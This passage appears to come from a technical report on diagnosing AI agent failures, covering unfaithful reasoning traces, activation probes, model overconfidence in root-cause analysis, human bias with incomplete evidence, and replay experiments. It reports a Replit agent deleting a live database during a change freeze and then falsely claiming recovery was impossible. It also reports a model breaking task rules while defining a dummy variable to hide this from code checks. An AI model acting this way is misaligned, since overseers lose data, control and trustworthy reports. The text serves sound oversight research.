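Reliability also depends on what influenced the model. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A note containing `lopez-2` would look like ordinary, helpful information to the support agent, so the agent's reasoning might be least likely to mention the note that misled it.

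These conditions matter more for diagnosis than for monitoring. A monitor that catches many bad runs is useful even if it misses some, but an investigator has to explain one particular run. A statement such as "I'll skip the registry check" is a strong lead, but an agent that wrote nothing about the registry may still have considered it.

Readers can misjudge a model's reasoning even when it is available. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models whether another model's security analysis of some code was correct, partly correct or incorrect, and gave the jury both the code and the correct answer. For DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury matched the human verdict 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. All three models accepted one coherent account of a security flaw, although the flaw could not have worked as described.

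### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. When asked about it, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked".

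In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him a rollback was impossible because all versions of the database had been destroyed. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups.

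The agent correctly reported what it had done but wrongly said the data could not be recovered. Its frank admission probably made the false claim more convincing, since someone who has just confessed to a disaster seems to have little reason to exaggerate it. A customer who believed the claim might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up on it. Establishing whether a backup existed required evidence beyond the agent's account, such as a list of backups from the database system.

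The claim that the agent "panicked" is harder to assess because it describes something inside the model, which screenshots of a conversation can't confirm. Replit didn't need to settle that question to add safeguards. Fortune lists the new ones as separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would limit the damage whatever had caused the deletion.

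### Testing agents' accounts of their own failures

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents that write a short explanation after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model, and worked in a simulated household. The explanations became repetitive in 16 tasks, and none of the 121 written for those tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 explanations for it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct instructions again before every attempt.

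Dixit and colleagues then replaced the open-ended self-diagnosis with a program that searched the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. They gave the agent the results along with the task description. The agent then named the right object in its explanations 86% of the time, though restating the task probably accounts for some of the improvement. It solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 when it had no memory of earlier attempts.

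A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, always named the right object, so newer models may no longer make that mistake. Another mistake seems less specific to weak models. In simulated online shopping, 56% of the repetitive explanations described only the symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the agent had overlooked. Repetitive explanations were less common in programming tasks where the agent could see which test had failed than in tasks that returned only a pass or a fail.

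Better models can still explain their own errors poorly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six recent models on judging the ages of writers. In 603 sessions, the researchers revealed the correct answer and then asked the model to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of 114 mentioned stereotypes. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models when it judged each case independently. An agent's readiness to admit a bias is therefore poor evidence that its next judgement will be better.

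### Measuring what happened inside the model

Activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text, could in principle show what the reasoning text leaves out. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The model used macros that the task ruled out, then defined a variable called `No_macro_used` that did nothing. A tool that translates activations into words described a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", which the model's reasoning didn't mention. An ordinary log of the script would have shown the macros and the useless variable, and the activations added a likely purpose.

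In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that internal measurements of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. It also reports that the model didn't always say so when it was aware of being tested.

Storing every activation would take a lot of space. A model with 48 layers and 5,120 values per layer produces 245,760 values per token. At two bytes each, that is about 0.5 megabytes per token, or 49 gigabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens. The text of the same run would fit in about one megabyte.

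Investigators can instead save only the text and feed it back through the model later to recompute the activations, as Li and colleagues did. This takes less storage than saving the activations, but it requires the exact model version and the exact text, including the instructions and raw reasoning. A summary won't work, because different words produce different activations. With a closed model, only the provider can do this, and only for as long as it keeps that version.

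Li and colleagues trained probes to predict, from DeepSeek-14B's activations, whether its written analysis of some code included steps such as identifying a security flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But programs that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the text already showed.

A stronger test is to change the activations. When Li and colleagues removed the pattern that one probe had learned, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This suggests the pattern had some influence, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.051$).

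They also tried to find where in the network a misleading hint took effect. The hint was a false statement that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model favors the correct answer over the hinted one, so $R$ is 0 if the copying has no effect and 1 if it restores the preference completely. Seven versions of the test found no compact location that controlled the effect. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed the location. 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, so someone who read them would usually have suspected the right cause. An investigator of a real failure would have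 less evidence than these researchers, because there would be no matching run without the misleading information. Several mechanisms may also fit the same activations, as the experiments on small networks showed.

### What each record can support

For many claims, an investigator needs an independent log, one that the surrounding software writes without relying on the model's account. The table applies this to the support case.

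| Record | What it can support alone | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | The agent wrote `lopez-2` before acting, and gave certain reasons | Whether those reasons drove the choice, what the prompt contained, whether a tool ran |
| Provider's summary | The provider's description of the reasoning | The same points, plus the exact wording and any doubts the agent expressed |
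| Hidden or unstored reasoning | Nothing about why the agent chose `lopez-2` | Everything about the choice |
| Explanation after the event | How the model answers when asked, and leads worth checking | What the agent did, why it did it, what state the database is in |
| Internal activations | Some information was detectable inside the model at a given step | Where the information came from, whether it changed the choice |

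Engineers could settle most of the factual points from the stored prompt and the database's own log, but to learn why the agent preferred one reference to another, they would have to change something and run the step again.

If the reasoning, its summary and a later explanation all indicate that the agent was at fault, they are not three independent pieces of evidence, because the provider made the summary from the reasoning and the model probably based its explanation on the same transcript. The stored prompt would be separate evidence.

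## Why investigators are confident on partial evidence

An investigator without separate evidence, such as the stored prompt, can still report that the record fits several causes, but many confidently name just one. Language models and people both do this, and they often work together. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports a survey in which 62% of 2,050 IT and engineering staff frequently used AI agents to find out why their systems had failed. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, sponsored the survey.

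### Naming one origin when the record fits two

Zhu and Pu gave their five models pairs of failed runs with different origins but identical records, and told them to abstain unless the evidence supported a single origin. Each of the 72 pairs came in a detailed version and a sparse one. The detailed version kept as many kinds of field as possible without revealing the real origin, so it should contain everything except the decisions. The sparse version kept as few as possible. The models also diagnosed versions of the same runs that contained enough evidence to identify the origin, so that Zhu and Pu could count unnecessary abstentions.

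In the table, an answer is unsupported if it names a single origin for a detailed but ambiguous record. The elimination prompt instructed the model to rule out other possible origins before answering.

| Model | Unsupported answers, basic prompt | Unsupported answers, elimination prompt | Unnecessary abstentions, basic prompt | Unnecessary abstentions, elimination prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
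| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the elimination prompt, most unsupported answers named a later step, such as the resolver's lookup or the final check, rather than either of the two real origins.

The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal. In Zhu and Pu's main experiment, which asked whether a fault had occurred, what type it was and where it originated, the models hardly ever abstained when the decisions were missing. In the abstention test, which asked only about the origin and stated the rule for abstaining, Claude Opus 5 named a step for only one ambiguous record in eight.

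Asking a model to eliminate rivals has a cost, because it also abstains more often when the evidence is good enough. Suppose a team considers an unsupported answer and an unnecessary abstention equally bad. Let $a$ be the drop in unsupported answers and $b$ the rise in unnecessary abstentions. The elimination prompt is then worth using if the share of ambiguous cases is above

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

This is about 5% for Claude Opus 5, 8% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that rarely sees ambiguous records might therefore prefer the basic prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already abstained on a quarter of the answerable cases.

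The elimination prompt made the other two models perform worse. Zhu and Pu report that the share of all cases in which the model either found the origin or correctly abstained fell from 38.0% to 25.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 38.9% to 26.6% for Qwen 3.7 Max. Sparse records made up a quarter of the cases, so a model could score 25% by abstaining on those and getting everything else wrong. Both models apparently stopped finding origins that the record contained, and still answered every detailed ambiguous case.

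When Zhu and Pu repeated the test on new runs, the elimination prompt reduced unsupported answers for four models, this time including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two milder changes, paraphrasing the prompt and asking for evidence that singled out one origin, had mixed effects. A team would have to test any such prompt on the model it uses.

### Does more detail make models more confident?

On the sparse records, no model gave an unsupported answer with any of the four prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max answered every ambiguous case when the record was detailed, even though the extra detail did not help distinguish the two origins. This suggests that a fuller record makes a model more likely to name a cause, even when the added detail doesn't help identify the right one.

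The test doesn't prove that the amount of detail was responsible, because the two versions also contained different kinds of information. The detailed version may have included a suspicious step that the sparse one lacked. The sparse version also had more placeholders, which probably made its gaps more obvious. An experiment could isolate the amount of detail by keeping the useful fields the same and varying the amount of irrelevant text.

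Zhu and Pu also caution that their detailed ambiguous records differed from the detailed answerable ones in ways they didn't fully control. A model could have abstained because of a superficial feature of the text, without recognising that two origins were possible. The test also recorded only whether a model answered, which is a rough measure of confidence.

Models have similar trouble with other kinds of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Extra reasoning training made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers. Those models are now old, but the range from 12.5% to 100% among Zhu and Pu's newer ones shows that the problem persists.

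*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but often fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable. If the same is true of diagnosis, some models may already detect when a record is ambiguous, and a better prompt could get them to report it. That would fit the drop of more than half in GPT-5.5's unsupported answers.

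### Agents that diagnose cloud outages

Research on cloud outages shows how a model arrives at an unsupported cause. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models alerts from two online systems and a map of how each system's parts were connected. The models had to return three ranked explanations for each fault. An explanation counted as correct only if it named both the right component and the right type of fault. The best accuracy for first-ranked explanations was 31% on the simpler system and 3.5% on the other.

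GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the diagnoses for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. It found an average of 4.6 to 5.1 failures per diagnosis, depending on how the diagnosing model had worked. The most common group of failures included citing alerts or measurements that didn't exist, relying on evidence too weak for the claim, and asserting causal links that neither the alerts nor the map supported. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's assessments and found them reliable.

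Correct answers were at least 45% less likely when a model settled on one explanation too early, stopped making progress, chose its evidence arbitrarily, or kept a belief that later evidence contradicted. These are correlations, and a hard case might cause both the bad habit and the wrong answer. Models also skipped steps. In a workflow that let it investigate one step at a time, the smaller Qwen 3 model explored the map in only 23.4% of runs, compared with an average of about 94.5% for the other models. In the rest of its runs, it had to guess how the fault had spread.

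The task probably produced some of the weak claims because it required three explanations. Riddell and colleagues observed that models with evidence for only one or two tended to add another to reach three. The models are also fairly old, and the largest has 104 billion parameters, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

Leaving out the alerts from traces often made diagnoses more accurate, by up to about 7 percentage points, which fits the idea that more detail can mislead. When the alerts were included, models concentrated on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as which services ran on the same machine. Removing metrics or logs made diagnoses worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from having less to read.

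A sparse record doesn't always make a model cautious, however. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested models on incident reports and found that they often made up plausible causes when the reports gave little context. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, had broken file uploads. The model correctly identified uploads as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". Zhu and Pu's sparse records had visible gaps and came with instructions to abstain. A short incident report can look complete, which may be why models guessed at a cause instead of abstaining.

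The wrong diagnosis in the upload case still scored well because the automatic scoring counted the words it shared with the correct answer. Many incident descriptions give a symptom and then its cause, so a model can match most of the words by describing the symptom accurately and inventing the cause. At the support desk, "an address update changed the wrong customer's record due to a database error" would share many words with the correct answer even though the database error is invented.

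A correct diagnosis can also lack supporting evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which an agent named the right component and cause but scored zero for the evidence it had collected. In other cases, agents misread useful evidence or were misled by the results of a badly specified query. The benchmark's analysis doesn't estimate how common these problems are. But a team that checks only whether past diagnoses were right could come to trust an agent that had merely guessed correctly.

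### Missing branches in a fault tree

People also tend to overlook what a record leaves out. *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted in 2012) studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and another for all other problems.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some students saw the full diagram, and others saw one with three branches missing. The researchers warned everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share of the failures to "other".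 The researchers later repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | People | "Other" in the full diagram | Correct share for "other" | Actual share for "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

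The "correct" shares come from estimates by the 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram, so they measure consistency, not how often cars really fail. When three branches were missing, students moved only 16% or 28% of the missing share to "other", depending on the group, and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

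Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Their figures suggest the mechanics did slightly better than that, since they moved 41% of the missing share, but this is a rough estimate because there were so few mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. An experienced engineer reading a trace probably has an advantage over a novice, but can't rely on experience to fill the gaps.

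In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations for the effect. A missing cause may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which problems count as "other" (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes (credibility). That trust is reasonable for a repair manual but less so for a trace, whose contents depend on default settings and dropped spans.

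The original study also found that people gave a branch more weight when the diagram split it in two. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. If this applies to traces, a component might attract suspicion because it appears as several separate entries, but longer entries alone might not matter much. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing Zhu and Pu's results to volume.

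### Confidence after hearing half the story

The fault-tree study measured how people divided the blame. Two later studies directly measured how confident people were when they had only part of the evidence.

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) describes a study of legal disputes in which some participants read arguments from only one side, while others, called jurors, read both. The participants then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Those who had read one side made predictions that leaned towards it, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had read both. The one-sided readers almost certainly knew that arguments were missing, because everyone knows that a legal dispute has two sides.

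In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher gave 1,261 people in the United States an article about whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral fact. The other participants read the neutral fact and only one set of arguments.

| Article | Recommended merging |
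|---|---|
| Arguments for merging only | about 88% |
| Both sets of arguments | 55% |
| Arguments for staying separate only | about 23% |

People who read only half the arguments rated their information just as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and considered themselves equally competent to decide. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one, averaging 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 in the control group. Among those who then read the missing arguments, average confidence fell to 67.

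The higher confidence may have come more from the absence of conflicting evidence than from the smaller amount of information. A one-sided article contains no evidence against its conclusion. The support desk's trace can have the same effect if it lacks the ticket and the registry. An investigator who suspects the resolver would find nothing to contradict that theory, because the evidence against it was in the missing fields.

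The researchers wrongly predicted that people would keep their first opinion after reading the other side. About two thirds did, but enough changed their minds that the groups recommended a merger about as often as the control group. The school was fictional, and people had no stake in it. An engineer who has already blamed a colleague's component in an incident report might be harder to persuade.

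Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not have known the article left out a set of arguments, and may have seen a hypothetical school as unimportant. An earlier experiment of theirs produced similar results. The study still shows that asking investigators whether they have enough information is a poor safeguard, because people with half the arguments gave the same answer as people with all of them.

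### Listing rival causes

The most direct remedy is to write down other possible causes before choosing one. The fault-tree results support this. When the diagram named the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, students attributed a total of 39% of failures to them. When the diagram omitted them, the share for "other" rose by only about 6 percentage points. People also give a cause more weight when it is split in two, so a list with five kinds of model error and one entry for "infrastructure" would probably bias the investigation towards the model.

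People rarely make such a list unprompted. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, proposed that people look for causes until they have just enough to explain an event, then ignore or dismiss the rest. That would explain why an investigator might stop at intake's summary and miss the note in the memory store. Participants dismissed other causes less when they were more motivated and the researchers confronted them with what they were doing.

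Listing several explanations is not enough by itself, though. Riddell and colleagues required three every time, and on the simpler system the correct one was among the best model's three in only 36% of cases, compared with 31% for its first choice alone, so the other two added little. Rival causes are more useful if the investigator works out what evidence each would have left and then looks for it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes intelligence analysts' formal version of this approach, an eight-step procedure for weighing alternative explanations that also leaves a record of what the analyst considered.

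The table applies the idea to the support case, on the assumption that the company logs tool arguments and database changes but not prompts, model outputs or the resolver's inputs.

| Possible cause | What it would have left | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Intake passed on `lopez-2` | `lopez-2` in intake's message to the agent | Nothing either way |
| A note from the memory store supplied `lopez-2` | `lopez-2` in a note in the agent's prompt | Nothing either way |
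| The agent replaced `lopez-1` with `lopez-2` | `lopez-1` in the prompt, `lopez-2` in the output | Nothing either way |
| The resolver looked up the wrong record | `lopez-1` going in, the other person's record coming out | Only what came out |
| The update tool changed a record it wasn't given | A mismatch between the tool's arguments and the database change | No mismatch |

The log rules out the update tool and leaves four possible causes. Without the middle column, an investigator could easily mistake the lack of evidence against the resolver for evidence that it was to blame. The table also shows what to look for next, such as the agent's prompt, which may show whether `lopez-2` came from intake or from the memory store if it can be recovered.

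Ruling out causes can still make a false one look certain if the true cause isn't on the list, as happened with the overloaded database. An entry for "something not listed" helps, but the students and mechanics had one and gave it far too little weight.

### Reporting the uncertainty

An investigator can also assign a probability to each remaining cause. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the causes given a 70% probability turn out to be right. Checking calibration requires cases in which someone later establishes the true cause.

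People are often badly calibrated without practice. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply 99% accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers first gave participants a 20-minute lecture on probability and urged them to match their odds to their accuracy. Participants still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions, and were right on 83% of those.

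Experts can make the same mistake. Slovic and colleagues also describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. The engineers were all estimating the same embankment, so they may have shared a wrong assumption. Seven investigators who read the same incomplete trace could also share one.

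The way teams score diagnoses can also discourage honest uncertainty. Zhu and Pu's main accuracy scores, like many others, give no credit for abstaining, so a model loses nothing by guessing. A team could instead give one point for a correct cause, none for abstaining, and take away $c$ points for a wrong cause. With a probability $p$ of being right, naming a cause is then worthwhile only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

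The penalty $c$ should depend on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do. In the earlier example, the record left a 70% chance that the agent was at fault and a 30% chance that intake was. If a wrong repair does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 67% and the investigator should name the agent. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%, and the investigator should report both possibilities and leave the cause open.

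## Testing a diagnosis by replay and intervention

When the record leaves several causes open, an investigator can sometimes choose between them with an experiment. If a note from the memory store led the agent to choose `lopez-2`, the agent should choose it less often without the note. A transcript can't test that prediction, because it shows only what happened with the note present. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should run such a test.

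Finding a mistake in a failed run isn't enough to explain the failure, since many mistakes do no harm. *VERSE* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 35.7% of the faults planted in successful runs made them fail. The rate ranged from 0.4% for cutting the context short to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop.

### Rerunning the address change

Suppose the engineers recover the full prompt that the support agent received at step 2. It contains intake's message, which names `lopez-1`, and a note from the memory store, which mentions `lopez-2`. They suspect the note and test it as follows:

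1. They restore the conversation, memory store and database to their state just before step 2.
2. They remove the note and change nothing else.
3. They let the same agent continue to the end 20 times, restoring the state before each run.
4. They repeat the 20 runs with the note left in.

They also remove an unrelated note of the same length to check whether shortening the prompt is enough to change the agent's behavior. The results below are invented.

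| Prompt at step 2 | Failed runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14 (70%) |
| Without the note that mentions `lopez-2` | 1 (5%) |
| Without an unrelated note | 13 (65%) |

The effect of a change is the failure rate of the unaltered replays minus that of the changed ones. Here it is $0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$, or 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 36 to 81), which is strong evidence that the note contributed to the failures.

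A single successful rerun would have been weak evidence. This agent succeeds in 30% of unaltered replays, so a useless change would appear to work 30% of the time. If the engineers tried five useless changes once each, the chance that at least one appeared to work would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%.

Real retries show the same problem. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 1,068 problems it had failed, solving 18.5% with a diagnosis of its mistake and 15.1% without one. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) reports that two models did worse when pointed to a suspect stretch of code than when they started again, by 4.9 and 9.6 points in one test, though only one of these differences was statistically significant.

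Unaltered replays may also suggest that the original failure was bad luck, as they would have if 19 of the 20 had succeeded. *Before the Fall* describes a search for the shortest opening part of a run after which replays keep failing. The search gave unstable results for 7 of 25 natural failures and 23 of 50 runs with mild planted faults, so a replay tool should be able to report that it found no clear step to blame.

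### Comparing replays from the same step

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark that includes this kind of control. It contains 62 failed runs by agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A language model reads a failed run and replaces one action. The original agent then continues from there five times. The score is its success rate minus the rate in five unaltered replays from the same step. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points.

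The unaltered replays have to start from the same step as the changed ones. Canale and Soulis selected failures that rarely recovered when replayed from an early step, with an average success rate of 3.5%. When they replayed the same failures unaltered from a random step, 27.7% succeeded. If they had used the early-step rate as the baseline, they would have credited much of that recovery to the diagnosis.

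In one of these failures, the agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but hadn't sent a complete email about it. The models suggested different corrections.

| Replacement action | Step | Successes after the change | Successes without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a complete email | 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up a particular order | 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
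| Change the amount of a refund | 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Five runs are few, and the difference between one and three unaltered successes at neighbouring steps could easily be chance.

### Letting the agent choose again

An investigator without a specific correction in mind can let the agent choose again at each step and see whether the outcome changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that choosing again at an early step also means choosing again at every later one, so a harmless early step can seem to matter.

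Suppose intake always passes on `lopez-1`, 70% of the agent's choices at step 2 are wrong, and nothing later can make the run succeed after a wrong choice.

| Replay starts at | Failure rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, intake reads the ticket | 70% | 30 points |
| Step 2, the agent attaches a reference | 70% | 30 points |
| Step 3, the agent reads the address policy | 100% | None |

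Step 1 appears to have an effect only because the replay also repeats step 2. Shah therefore blames the latest step with a statistically clear effect, which here is step 2. This rule selects the last chance to avoid failure, so it is closer to TraceElephant's definition of the origin than to the one in Who&When. It could select the wrong step if the agent occasionally noticed its mistake at step 5. With enough replays, that small chance of recovery would become statistically clear, and the rule would select step 5.

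### How much replay has helped

Chen and colleagues tested whether replay would help GPT-4o diagnose the failures in TraceElephant. The model first read the trace and named up to three suspect steps, with the output it would have expected from each. It then altered the input to a suspect step, ran the system from there, and checked whether the next three steps went as expected. This raised accuracy in naming the faulty step from 30.3% with the static trace to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers across 220 failures. Accuracy in naming the component barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.7%.

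This form of replay could find the origin only if it was among the model's first three suspects. Chen and colleagues also deliberately stopped after three steps, because later randomness and weaknesses elsewhere in the system could hide the benefit of a good correction. The test therefore shows whether the agent's behavior improved near the suspect step, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

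DoVer, the system built by Ma and colleagues, lets the run continue to the end. It divides a failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, GPT-4o suggests a faulty step and rewrites the plan or instruction there. DoVer then restores the saved state and runs the edited version three times. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but made little or no progress. The table shows the results for Magentic-One on three sets of tasks.

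| Tasks | Edits | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, GPT-4o had blamed a browsing agent for not finding a file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it did, and the task still failed. (The agent had already opened it in the original run.)

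Many tests were inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the edit. One edit instructed the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

DoVer compares edited runs with the original failure, not with unaltered replays. If a run had a 30% chance of succeeding when replayed unaltered, an edit with no effect would still produce at least two successes out of three in 22% of tests. Some of the diagnoses may therefore have been validated by chance.

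*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label failures automatically. A language model that knew the correct answer proposed a small correction to the first step of a failed run, and the system ran again from there. If the run still failed, the model moved to the next step. The search stopped at the first success and labelled the corrected step as the origin of the failure. *AgenTracer* also planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. Together, the two methods produced over 2,000 labelled failures.

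AgenTracer-8B, a small model trained on these, diagnoses a trace by reading it, without any replay. On the hand-built systems in Who&When, it found 20.7% of the origins, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for the same model before training. It beat Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, by only one or two cases. On the automatically built systems, it scored 42.9% to Claude's 40.7% when both had the correct answer to the task, and 37.3% to Claude's 38.8% when neither did.

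The training clearly helped, but many of the labels could be wrong, because a single lucky rerun ends the search. If ten harmless steps come before the real mistake, and each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the search would stop too early 65% of the time.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome of a replay to improve the diagnosis itself. The method is for silent failures, in which a run ends badly without raising an error. It picks a suspect step, patches it and replays the run. If the patched run succeeds, the method uses that result as evidence in its final choice of step. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model, with the largest gains on traces of structured tool use. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its tests included placebo patches and patches at the wrong step, but did not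 measure how closely the replays matched the original runs.

### What a replay needs from the record

A log of messages is not enough to replay a run. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for DoVer, so they ran the tasks again and saved the system's state at every step. The table lists what the engineers would need to replay the address change.

| What to record | What it includes | What could happen without it |
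|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs | Instructions, ticket, earlier messages and notes, exactly as the model received them | The replay leaves out the note that misled the agent |
| Model version and settings | Exact model, temperature, output limits, any random seed | A newer model chooses `lopez-1`, and the note looks harmless |
| Tool responses | Arguments, results, errors and the version of each tool | The agent sees a different list of customers |
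| Memory | Contents of the store, and what each search returned | Someone has since deleted the note |
| Environment | Database, files, clock and random-number generators | The new address is already in the wrong record when the replay starts |

Even a detailed snapshot can leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replayed a fixed series of actions from each. Replays from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't saved the position of the random-number generator, so the tools failed at different moments. Saving that position removed all the differences.

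An engineer who compared replays only with one another would have missed this problem. The problem never changed the final outcome in this test, and the test didn't involve a language model, so it is unclear how often such a gap would lead to a wrong diagnosis. Canale and Soulis guard against it by rerunning every recorded action and checking that each result is identical to the original before they change anything.

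Exact replay is harder with a model that a provider runs. Shah explains that its outputs can vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the provider processes many customers' requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Engineers can replay a run exactly with a model on the company's own machine if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. With a provider's model, they can measure how often a replay repeats the original action and compare failure rates over many runs.

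The conversation and the environment must also match. If the engineers delete every mention of `lopez-2` from the conversation but leave the new address in the wrong customer's record, the agent starts from a situation that could never have occurred.

### When recorded tool responses mislead

Engineers often give the agent recorded responses to avoid calling real tools. This is safe unless a change to the run would have led to a different response. In the support case, relying on the recorded response could lead the engineers to blame the resolver, even though it works correctly.

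| Change | Resolver's response in the replay | Outcome | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Recorded: the wrong person's record | Fails | |
| The agent attaches `lopez-1` at step 2 | Recorded: the wrong person's record | Fails | Step 2 wasn't the cause |
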